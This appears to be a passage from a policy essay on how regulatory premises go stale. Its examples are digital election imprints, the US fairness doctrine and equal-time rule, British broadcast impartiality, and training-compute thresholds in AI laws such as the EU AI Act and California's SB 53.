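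Voters may miss an imprint that is not inside the post itself. One commenter told the FEC that users click on only 0.9% of Facebook adverts on average. If voters open profile pages about as rarely, which is a guess, fewer than one viewer in a hundred would see an imprint placed there. That imprint is also lost when somebody downloads the post and shares it elsewhere.

### Material with no traceable maker

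Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a video of a candidate saying something she never said, then posts it from a new account under an invented name. British law requires no imprint if the poster is a private individual who has not paid a platform. It does require one if a registered party is behind the account, but anyone willing to fake the video will leave it off. The post looks the same to viewers in both cases. Although the imprint was partly meant to identify the maker, viewers can learn nothing from its absence until officials have found the maker themselves.

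Anonymous leaflets cause the same problem, but they are easier to trace because someone had to print and deliver them, and the printer's name gives the police a second person to ask. The digital duty has no equivalent of the printer. A platform could fill that role, because it holds records of accounts and payments, but the offence applies only to the promoter and anyone the promoter is acting for. A label saying that AI made the video would warn viewers but not tell them whose it was.

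The Representation of the People Bill would close part of the gap. According to the Electoral Reform Society, it extends the duty to unpaid posts by campaign groups too small to register, as a Scottish Act did in 2025. Material from political entities would also have to name the party they are affiliated with, according to *Briefing on the Elections Bill* by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. Some evidence supports this second change. The Electoral Reform Society cites experiments in which partisan material gained an advantage from a non-partisan label. The advantage was larger against material with party branding than against material with an ordinary imprint, which suggests that viewers learn more from a party's name than from a promoter's name and address. Neither change would cover individuals who use invented names.

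Payment is an equally weak test. The American rule applies only to adverts that someone pays to place. One commenter wanted the FEC to require disclaimers on content that cost money to produce, even if it was posted free, but the FEC kept the paid-placement test. The proposal would have covered an expensive film posted on a campaign's own page, but little AI material, because making a clip now costs almost nothing.

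### Would neutral wording have helped?

Lawmakers can try to avoid such delays by drafting in technology-neutral terms, so that a rule covers campaign material published by any means. Bert-Jaap Koops's *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (2006) treats this as a sensible starting point, provided that people can still tell what the law requires of them. Paul Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) argues against neutral wording. When a statute is tied to one technology, Ohm reasons, a change in the technology makes legislators reconsider the question, whereas neutral wording extends old powers to settings that nobody debated.

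If Ohm is right, a rule written for print should have led Parliament to revisit it. Parliament did, and the review was useful because the print duty has no exemption for private individuals. Extending it automatically might have forced voters to put their home addresses on posts about a candidate. But Parliament took two decades to act. Ohm was writing about surveillance, where an outdated statute can leave the police without a power they want, so they lobby for a new one. An outdated imprint rule instead frees parties from a duty, and those parties sit in the legislature that would have to reimpose it. Narrow wording leads legislators to revisit a law only when leaving it outdated hurts someone with influence.

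The American case gives Koops's position more support. In 2002 Congress ended its list of covered media with "any other form of general public political advertising", and this catch-all allowed the court to undo the FEC's exclusion of the internet without a new statute. The FEC's narrower word, "website", was out of date within a decade, once voters had moved to apps and streaming. Yet neutral wording also caused the uncertainty that Koops warned about. "Similar small items" could plausibly include or exclude a Facebook advert, and the FEC's commissioners deadlocked over which. One commenter raised a version of Ohm's objection, that the new definition would "presumptively" extend regulation to all future technology. The FEC replied that the definition covered only paid advertising on systems that somebody else owns or controls.

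The British audit suggests combining broad terms with specific details. The statute's broad terms cover podcasts, WhatsApp messages and AI-generated video without amendment, but campaigners had trouble with "legible" and "reasonably practicable". Dommett and colleagues recommend more detail, and cite an Australian rule for printed material that requires text to contrast with its background and be legible at the intended reading distance. The FEC's rule already has such details, including a four-second minimum for video disclaimers. In Britain the Commission can propose such details as revisions to its guidance, which is easier than passing another Act.

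Neutral wording would not have solved the problem of the untraceable maker. Both countries' rules are neutral about the medium, but they cover only paid material and, in Britain, unpaid posts from recognised campaigners. A private individual's unpaid post falls outside both rules, whatever technology produced it.

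## Broadcast balance: a duty justified by scarce airwaves

The American fairness doctrine, in force from 1949 to 1987, required radio and television stations to air opposing views on controversial issues. Its supporters argued that stations should be treated more strictly than newspapers because stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, which limits how many can operate.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, created the fairness doctrine. The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) describes it as two duties. A station had to cover controversial issues of vital importance to its community. When it covered any controversial issue of public importance, it also had to give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views. The station chose the issues, the speakers and the format, and it did not have to give each side the same amount of time.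 A listener who thought a station one-sided had to complain to the station first, then bring the FCC evidence of a breach. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, the penalties ranged from an order to correct the programming to refusal to renew the station's licence.

### The premise in court

The Supreme Court stated the scarcity premise in 1943, when radio networks challenged FCC rules on their contracts with local stations. The Court reasoned that there were too few frequencies for all the applicants, so the government had to choose among them and could consider more than engineering in choosing.

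In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969) the Court used the same premise to uphold the fairness doctrine. A Pennsylvania station had carried a preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook and refused him free time to reply, which the FCC then ordered it to provide. The justices held that a licence holder uses a public resource that others must do without, and that the public's right to hear a range of ideas comes before the broadcaster's wishes.

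Five years later the Court unanimously struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply to attacks in newspapers. The justices reasoned that editors faced with such a duty might decide it was safest to avoid controversy. Station managers could have made the same decision. The difference between the two cases was the belief that frequencies were scarce and newsprint was not, so the doctrine could not survive in court without that belief.

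*Red Lion* also rested on a factual claim about how stations behaved. The FCC had told the Court that it had no evidence that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversy. The justices accepted this but said they would reconsider if experience showed the opposite. In 1985, when the doctrine was 36 years old, the FCC admitted that it had "never specifically made an empirical assessment" of whether the doctrine worked.

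As early as 1968, a federal appeals court suggested that some old FCC policies might not survive "the modern proliferation of broadcasting outlets". In 1973 the Supreme Court said of broadcasting that "solutions adequate a decade ago are not necessarily so now". The FCC reviewed the doctrine the following year and kept it, reasoning that it had to deal with existing channels, not future technologies.

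### Counting stations

Broadcasters first challenged two offshoots of the fairness doctrine, petitioning against both in 1980. The personal-attack rule, which was at issue in the Red Lion case, applied when a station aired an attack on someone's honesty or character during a discussion of a public issue. The station had to notify the person attacked and offer them time to reply. The other rule gave candidates a right to answer a station's editorial against them. The FCC opened a proceeding on the two rules in June 1983 and a separate inquiry into the whole fairness doctrine in May 1984.

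That July the Supreme Court gave the inquiry more weight. In a footnote to *FCC v. League of Women Voters*, the justices noted that critics, including the FCC's own chairman, thought cable and satellite television had made scarcity obsolete. They wrote that they would not revisit their approach without "some signal from Congress or the FCC" that technology had advanced far enough.

More than a hundred parties filed formal comments, and the FCC published its answer in August 1985. Its case against the scarcity premise rested mainly on these counts of stations on the air:

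| Stations | 1949 | 1969 (*Red Lion*) | 1974 (last review) | 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 2,564 | 6,595 | 7,501 | 9,766 |
| Television | 51 | 837 | 938 | 1,208 |

The FCC also measured what a household could receive. In 1964, 59% of homes with a television could pick up five or more stations. That share rose to 83% by 1972 and 96% by 1984, without counting cable. The FCC then also counted cable, satellite services, newspapers and magazines, reasoning that people use them all to follow public affairs.

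The table shows real growth, but not when scarcity ended. About 56% of the radio stations added between 1949 and 1985, and 68% of the television stations, were already broadcasting when the Court decided *Red Lion*. Between the FCC's 1974 review, which kept the doctrine, and its 1985 report, which condemned it, the numbers of radio and television stations each grew by roughly 30%. Nobody had said beforehand how many stations would be enough, so the Commission could choose when to call a steady rise decisive. The chairman, Mark Fowler, had co-written a 1982 article arguing for a market approach to broadcasting, and a Commission with different members might have read the same table and waited.

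Two public-interest groups that defended the doctrine, the Media Access Project and the Telecommunications Research and Action Center, disputed the FCC's measure of scarcity. They argued that scarcity meant having more would-be broadcasters than frequencies, and that this had not changed. The FCC did not deny this, but replied that a shortage of frequencies may justify licensing without justifying control over what licence holders say. This is a fair legal argument, but it is about what scarcity justifies, and the FCC could have made it even if the number of stations had not grown.

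Others, including General Motors and the Democratic National Committee, pointed to surveys in which Americans named television as their main and most trusted source of news. If one medium dominates, a long list of alternatives overstates the choice people have. The FCC answered that respondents could name several sources, and concluded from this that the sources were interchangeable. That does not follow, because someone who watches television every night and sometimes reads a paper would name both.

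### Did the doctrine silence stations?

The FCC also found that the doctrine reduced the coverage it was meant to increase. The reasoning starts from a difference between the doctrine's two duties. A station could meet the duty to cover important issues with a little programming, and the FCC hardly ever enforced it. By 1977 it had upheld only one complaint under that duty. The duty to air contrasting views applied to every controversial programme and produced nearly all the complaints.

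Suppose a station has already aired a few programmes on local controversies and is considering a series on nuclear power. Running the series may bring a complaint, legal fees, free airtime for opponents and, at worst, trouble renewing its licence. Leaving it out carries no penalty, so a cautious manager drops it. WXUR, an evangelist station, had lost its licence partly over fairness violations although, by the FCC's own account, it had aired an enormous amount of controversial programming.

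The evidence that managers behaved this way was weaker than the reasoning. The National Association of Broadcasters supplied 45 examples, and the FCC counted 60 in all, including stations that refused political adverts or would not broadcast editorials. Many came from companies that wanted the doctrine abolished. Some were anonymous, some concerned the personal-attack rule, and critics complained that others had already appeared in books and in testimony to Congress. The FCC thought it significant that no broadcaster reported covering more controversy because of the doctrine, but station owners had little to gain from praising a regulation to their regulator. The Commission had shown that the doctrine deterred some programmes, but had not measured how many others it prompted.

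The finding mattered because, if the doctrine suppressed speech, it failed the Court's own test in *Red Lion* however many stations there were. The finding also suggests that a premise was doubtful from the beginning, since the mechanism doesn't depend on cable or satellites and a station manager in 1949 had the same reasons to avoid trouble.

### A finding without a repeal

The FCC declared that the doctrine worked against the public interest but continued to enforce it. Congress had mentioned broadcasters' fairness obligations in a 1959 amendment to the Communications Act, and the Commission was not sure whether this had turned its policy into a statute. Because of this uncertainty, and because bills on the doctrine were pending, the FCC left the matter to Congress.

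In the meantime, the FCC enforced the doctrine against stations including WTVH in Syracuse, New York, owned by Meredith Corporation. In the summer of 1982 WTVH had run adverts calling the Nine Mile II nuclear plant a "sound investment for New York". The Syracuse Peace Council complained that viewers had not heard the other side, and in 1984 the FCC agreed. Meredith replied that the doctrine was unconstitutional. The FCC declined to consider the argument, which it thought better left to Congress and the courts.

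In 1986 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, held that the 1959 amendment had not made the doctrine a statutory requirement. In 1987 the same court sent Meredith's case back to the FCC, ruling that the agency could not ignore a constitutional defence to its own policy. The FCC had to address that defence unless it dropped the doctrine as contrary to the public interest. Congress passed a bill that year to write the doctrine into law, but President Reagan vetoed it. In August the FCC ruled for Meredith, declaring that the doctrine violated the First Amendment and no longer served the public interest.

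The Syracuse Peace Council appealed and lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Syracuse Peace Council v. Federal Communications Commission* (1989). All three judges accepted the FCC's findings on outlets and on the doctrine's deterrent effect. Judge Stephen Williams described the Commission's factual judgments as almost entirely predictions, to which courts owe great deference, and doubted that experience without the doctrine would end the dispute, because of the difficulty of "measuring the immeasurable". Two judges upheld the repeal as a reasonable policy choice and did not decide the constitutional question. Judge Kenneth Starr would have decided it, and Chief Judge Patricia Wald dissented over the duty to cover important issues, which she thought the FCC had dropped without good reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1990.

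The FCC formally accepted in 1985 that the premise had failed and repealed the doctrine in 1987, a much shorter interval than for British digital imprints. It could act quickly because the doctrine was its own policy, though it spent most of those two years unsure that it had the power to act. The personal-attack and political-editorial rules, which were built on the doctrine, outlasted it. The commissioners deadlocked over them in 1998, and the rules remained in force until October 2000, when the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to repeal them, twenty years after the broadcasters' petition.

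The judges in 1989 decided the case on policy grounds, so *Red Lion* was never overruled. The best-known rule based on scarcity ended, but scarcity remains a constitutional justification for other duties on broadcasters.

### Was scarcity ever a good reason?

The economist Ronald Coase had rejected the premise ten years before *Red Lion*. In *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959), he argued that land, steel and paper are also scarce, in that people want more than there is, and that prices decide who gets them. Applicants for frequencies outnumbered the frequencies because the government gave licences away. He attributed the interference that had plagued early radio to the lack of property rights in frequencies. His remedy was enforceable rights to use a frequency, which holders could buy and sell, and he saw no reason in interference for officials to supervise what was broadcast.

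If Coase was right, the scarcity premise was wrong from the start, and the fairness doctrine was badly designed even before it became outdated. Counting stations could never have revealed that mistake. American policy later moved toward his view on allocation when the FCC began auctioning spectrum in 1994.

Coase's argument does not refute the claim that most people had few broadcasters to choose from. A price can decide who gets a frequency, but it does not change how many stations reach a particular house. In 1964, 41% of homes with a television received four stations or fewer. The claim was true then and false by 1984, which makes it a stale premise in the strict sense. Yet it would not have been enough to justify the duty in court. In 1974 the Supreme Court refused to let Florida impose a right of reply on newspapers, even though many American cities had only one daily. The courts relied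 instead on the claim that Coase had refuted, although the FCC did measure how many stations people could receive.

The doctrine's defenders had a third answer, which did not depend on any claim about frequencies. The FCC's founding report of 1949 based the doctrine on the public's right to be informed and to be presented with different attitudes and viewpoints. More channels do not secure this right if each person listens to only one. The United Church of Christ argued that extreme right-wing broadcasters had gained great influence across large parts of the country in the 1960s, and that the doctrine had served its purpose if it helped to moderate them. The FCC saw this as an argument against the doctrine, because it described the government suppressing opinions.

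The underlying disagreement is about whether balance should exist in each station's output or in everything available to the public. The FCC chose the second, and wrote that its concerns were "best limited to considerations involving the availability of information sources", not how people used them. But it also assured the public that people would be sufficiently exposed to controversial issues, and the number of transmitters is poor evidence of what people actually watch or hear.

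Political talk radio grew quickly after the 1987 repeal, as the FCC's theory predicted, and much of it was one-sided, as the defenders had feared. It is hard to say how much of the growth the repeal caused. FM stations had already overtaken AM because they sounded better, so AM owners who had lost their music listeners needed other programmes anyway.

### Equal time on television and none online

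The repeal left the equal-time rule in place because Congress had written it into section 315 of the Communications Act. A station that lets a legally qualified candidate use its facilities must offer rivals for the same office comparable time and placement. In 1959 the FCC applied the rule to a candidate's appearance on an ordinary newscast. Congress responded with an amendment exempting genuine newscasts, news interviews, documentaries and live coverage of news events. That amendment later left the FCC unsure about the fairness doctrine.

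FCC staff gradually extended the interview exemption to entertainment programs. A 2002 ruling covered *The View*, ABC's daytime talk show. A 2006 ruling covered the interviews on *The Tonight Show with Jay Leno*, after a complaint about an appearance by Arnold Schwarzenegger, then governor of California. Producers read the rulings as protecting talk shows in general.

In January 2026 the FCC (2026) told television stations that each exemption applies only to the programme for which it was requested, as the programme was at the time, and that the agency had seen no evidence that any late-night or daytime talk show now on air would qualify. Commissioner Gomez (2026) replied that "nothing has fundamentally changed", since the Commission had adopted no new rule or interpretation. This was formally correct, because the guidance came from the agency's staff, but broadcasters still had to decide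 whether to risk a complaint.

The guidance followed a report by the Media Research Center, a conservative media monitor. According to the Washington Examiner's *FCC warns late-night and daytime talk shows about political equal-time exemptions*, the center counted 31 Democrats and no elected Republicans among the guests on late-night shows between July and December 2025. The count may well show a lopsided guest list, but it is weak evidence about compliance, because the rule applies to candidates and most elected officials are not running for office at any given time.

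ABC petitioned the FCC in May to confirm that *The View* is exempt, and the FCC invited public comment. In its final submission, made public in July, the network argued that the Commission had settled the question in 2002 (Noveck, 2026, *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over ‘The View’*). *‘The View’ throttles back political candidate bookings following FCC inquiry* (Tani, 2026) found that the show had cut its bookings of candidates since February, in a year of congressional elections. One programme is a small sample, but this is the response the FCC described in 1985, when it held that a duty to give time to the other side makes stations avoid the subject.

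The FCC justifies the rule on the grounds that stations have received "a valuable public resource (namely, spectrum)". This is narrower than the premise of 1943. The FCC claims that broadcasters owe something in return for what they were given, not that voters have few places to hear a candidate, so its claim remains true however many other outlets there are. The weakness is that the regulations do not apply to cable channels or other forms of distribution, as the FCC notes in the next sentence of its guidance. A candidate can spend an hour with a sympathetic host on YouTube without giving rivals a claim to any time, while ten minutes on a broadcast talk show may entitle each rival to ten minutes. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank that filed comments on ABC's petition, argues that the rule is probably unconstitutional because it burdens political interviews in some media and not in others.

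The FCC's attention has been uneven even among broadcasters. Section 315 also covers radio, but the January guidance is addressed to television stations. *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule* (Terry and Ugland, 2026) compares the treatment of late-night television with that of talk radio. The Commission asked whether a 2002 exemption from the 1934 rule still fit the facts, but did not ask the same about the rule itself.

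The 1985 report had also warned that people in office could abuse such rules for partisan ends. In April 2026 the FCC ordered eight stations owned by ABC to apply for licence renewal years early, shortly after a joke by the network's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel angered President Trump. On 25 November a federal judge, Loren AliKhan, blocked the reviews. *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*, by Kunzelman and Bedayn, quotes her as writing, "This is not a close case." According to NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026), she found that the reviews were retaliation for speech that included critical remarks by the hosts of *The View*. The FCC says that she was wrong on the facts and the law. Her order concerns the licences and leaves the equal-time dispute open.

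### Due impartiality in Britain

British law still requires each broadcaster to do something close to what the fairness doctrine required. Parliament imposed a duty of "due impartiality" on commercial television at its start in 1954, when there was a single commercial channel. It renewed the duty in the Communications Act 2003, when satellite and cable viewers had hundreds of channels, so it cannot have been relying on a shortage of channels. The duty comes with the licence, so it binds satellite channels as well as those that use scarce frequencies. Its premise is that people should be able to trust what licensed television and radio tell them about politics. "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the programme, and a broadcaster may achieve balance over a series of programmes rather than in each one.

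Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the duty, and its hardest cases have involved GB News, a channel launched in 2021. On 12 February 2024 the channel broadcast an hour in which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, took questions from a studio audience. More than 500 people complained, according to *A fine old mess* (Stanley, 2026). GB News claimed it had been discussing a similar programme with the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, but none was confirmed. Ofcom found a breach, waited until after the general election to decide on a penalty, and fined the channel £100,000.

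On 4 December 2026 the High Court rejected GB News's challenge to the finding and refused it permission to contest the fine, as Crane (2026) reports in *Anya Proops KC, Christopher Knight KC, David Glen and Raphael Hogarth*. RadioToday's *GB News loses court challenge over Ofcom fine* (2026) reports that the channel was considering an appeal. The ruling came nearly three years after the broadcast and more than two years after the election that the programme might have influenced. Ofcom had lost an earlier case in February 2025, when the same court quashed findings against GB News programmes presented by the Conservative politician Jacob Rees-Mogg, because Ofcom had applied a rule about news programmes to current affairs.

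Critics say that Ofcom seldom tries to enforce balance. For *GB News seems to have become Reform TV* (2026), Rusbridger, a former editor of the *Guardian*, recruited 20 experienced journalists to watch 15 hours of the channel's peak-time output. He concluded that the research seemed to bear out the charge that GB News had become a channel for the party Reform UK. Because a critic chose the reviewers, they were not neutral judges, but the exercise was more systematic than a tally of complaints. *Former Ofcom Standards Chief Condemns Watchdog's 'Two Tier' Approach to GB News* (Mortimer, 2026) reports similar criticism from a former Ofcom official. In November the High Court allowed a challenge to Ofcom's refusal to investigate another channel, TalkTV, partly on grounds of impartiality, according to *WIN* (2026) by Good Law Project, the campaign group that brought the case.

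An exchange in Parliament that October showed how far Ofcom's thinking may have moved. When MPs asked its new chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, about critics such as Rusbridger and Stewart Purvis, a former Ofcom executive, he encouraged the two men to set up "a left-wing version of GB News", according to Barnett (2026) in *Ofcom is not doing its job on impartiality*. Barnett, who has advised Parliament on broadcasting, thinks Ofcom misunderstands the law, and the remark is hard to reconcile with it. Two opposing partisan channels would satisfy the FCC of 1985, which looked for balance across the whole market, but the British Act requires each service to be impartial on its own. If Cheshire was serious, the regulator was applying a premise that Parliament has not adopted.

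Parliament's own premise is also becoming harder to defend, for a different reason. Ofcom's 2024 survey of news habits found that online sources were about as widely used as television, and the impartiality duty does not apply online. If GB News had shown the Sunak programme only on YouTube, Ofcom could not have found a breach. Ministers told Mortimer that they were "exploring what action to take" about MPs who present programmes on GB News. A ban that covered only licensed channels would still let those MPs present the same programmes online.

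## Compute thresholds: training size as a measure of AI capability

Some AI laws determine which models to regulate by their training compute, the total number of operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOP), that computers perform to train a model. Lawmakers use training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, as British election law uses money as a proxy for influence.

According to Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100, a chip used to train AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 floating-point operations (FLOP) in a week at its full rated speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,000 chips running for a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000.

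### Why lawmakers chose compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025.

American rules have used a threshold ten times higher, 10^26 operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models above it, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the same threshold. Developers above it must publish information about new models and report critical safety incidents. Only those that also have annual revenue above $500 million face the heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic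 risks. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for measuring compute. Researchers had found what they call scaling laws: more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts data it has not seen, and models with lower loss tend to be more capable. Estimating compute is simple and inexpensive, and a developer can do it before training begins, whereas a test of ability needs a finished model. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model, so there is little to gain from evasion. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares small companies, and a cloud provider that rents out the chips can confirm how much a customer used.

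The compute threshold was meant only as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine. Tests of each model would then determine what safeguards it needed.

Even as a filter, a compute threshold depends on four assumptions: that a given ability keeps requiring roughly the same amount of compute, that training determines most of what a model can do, that few enough models cross the threshold for regulators to examine them properly, and that someone outside the company can find out how much compute was used in training.

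### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep getting more capability from each training operation through better model designs, cleaner data and improved training methods. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast this happens by combining the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale and fitting the equation C = k × ln(F) + b. Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms.

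Measuring k required models that differed in size but shared a recipe. Three families had enough data, all from Meta's Llama series, and their average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

Suppose training a model to have a certain ability takes 10^26 FLOP today. At a sixfold reduction per year, it will take about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in a year and drop below 10^25 after ln 10 / ln 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months. A model with that ability would then be just under the EU's threshold for its presumption and at about a tenth of the threshold in California's law.

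The sixfold figure is uncertain, mostly because k is. The Llama 2 models imply a fourfold gain each year and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from 1 (no gain) to 50. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured efficiency more directly. They trained small models using the published recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

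| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Compute needed after one year, starting from 10^26 | Time to fall below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× | Patel and Han | 5.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 4× | Ho and colleagues, Llama 2 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 20 months |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.7 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| 20× | Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | 5 × 10^24 | 9 months |
| 50× | Ho and colleagues, top of range | 2 × 10^24 | 7 months |

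Patel and Han left out everything developers do to a model after its initial training, and their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU's threshold. Ho and colleagues included models that had learned to reason through later training, so their estimate covers more of the progress and is more relevant to a threshold, because regulators care about the finished model. But even if the compute needed for a given ability falls by only a factor of 1.9 a year, it drops from the American threshold to the European one in under four years, and legislatures seldom revise statutes that fast.

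Some of this time passes between agreeing a rule and applying it. EU negotiators agreed the AI Act in December 2023, 20 months before the duties for large models began. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP at the time of the deal needed about 5 × 10^23, a twentieth as much, when the duties began.

Heim and Koessler had anticipated the problem and advised regulators to update the threshold. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, and they did not think the threshold should necessarily be lowered. There is a case for raising it if tests show that models near it pose little risk, or if cheaper chips bring smaller developers over it, since the duties weigh more heavily on them. Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less accurate, but that alone does not show whether to raise or lower it.

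### Ability that pretraining does not measure

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks such as math problems and receives a reward when it succeeds. The scaling laws behind compute thresholds describe pretraining.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Training after that stage usually used about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of, so including it would barely change the total. The AI Act's preamble and SB 53 both count it. Heim and Koessler also cited research showing that improvements made after pretraining could raise a model's ability as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute. If a developer can gain that much for a few per cent more compute,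 the total understates the model's ability whether or not lawmakers count the later training.

That is roughly what happened next. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that training models to reason offered gains comparable to those from bigger pretraining runs, for a tiny fraction of the cost. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The article links the faster growth to reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning.

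The clearest figures come from the companies. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, where a lower loss means better prediction. According to 机器之心, its main rival, Anthropic, then compared those losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
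| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but their index scores differ by 22 points. For comparison, GPT-3.5 and the first GPT-4 are only about 7 points apart on Epoch AI's public version of the index. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same text-prediction loss but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

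A model's ability also depends on how much compute it uses when it runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking tasks with different limits on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. It rated each model by its time horizon. In this study, a model with a two-hour time horizon completes 80% of tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the time horizon of the best models from about 2 hours to 14. One simulated attack would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and models finished it only when they had at least 30 million tokens.

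Training compute was identical before and after the increase, so a threshold cannot detect the difference. At first, only people who can pay for the extra ability can use it, but token prices keep falling, and a task that is too expensive at a model's release may be affordable a year later. But on a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI found that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, as it can with code.

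### More models above the line

Better methods let some strong models stay below a fixed compute threshold, while growing budgets push more models over it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of public models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, with two above 10^26. It forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

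They assumed that the compute devoted to AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and that developers would divide it between large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Under these assumptions, the count rises faster each year. Their figures do not translate directly into the number of regulated models, since some Chinese models will never go on sale in Europe, and a company that modifies someone else's model may become subject to the rules itself.

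A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result using a different method. It identified xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model above 10^26. It projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its pessimistic scenario, 80 in its optimistic one) and more than 200 by 2030.

A long list matters if most of the models on it are harmless by the standards of the day. Grok 3 scored 139 on the Capabilities Index, but by the end of 2025 small, cheap models such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 had overtaken it, and the best model scored 154. A developer that repeats Grok 3's training run will have the same duties in California, though its model will be far behind the leaders. Growth in the number of models can instead be a reason for more regulators, because if a model at 10^25 can help someone build a weapon,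 165 of them are more dangerous than 30.

Kumar and Manning proposed a threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. They forecast that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload manageable, but the proposal assumes that the models worth watching are always among those trained with the most compute.

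### From the first warnings to the December 2026 disclosures

The computer scientist Sara Hooker warned in 2024 that compute was a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds might soon become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that she had overlooked a threshold's purpose, since an imperfect filter can still be useful if better tests follow it. The EU had already chosen its threshold by then, but California had not. Its legislature passed SB 53 after both papers and after both forecasts of how many models would exceed the threshold. Two public models were above 10^26 in April 2025, so the legislature had some reason to think that threshold marked the top of the market.

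By June 2026 Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, was urging lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish explained why on 4 December, writing that most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude and that much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules.

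Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point that day in a longer article. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer that did nothing to slow its own research might still stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26. He objected to using the total compute of one training run to measure ability, but he still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, generating training data and RL.

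The disclosure closely fits the earlier arithmetic. SB 53 became law a little over 14 months before McCandlish's post. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that needed 10^26 operations when the bill was signed would now need about 1.2 × 10^25. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 in December 2026 would restore its original reach for only about a month, until that ability needed less than 10^25. The disclosure also bears out Hooker's warning about speed. Heim and Koessler's defence of filters still holds, but their filter was meant to catch the strongest models, and some of those now fall below California's threshold.

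David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticized the lower threshold four days earlier. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that 10^25 was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models. He argued that startups building much weaker systems would have to comply with rules meant for the most advanced ones, and that large companies could absorb the cost more easily.

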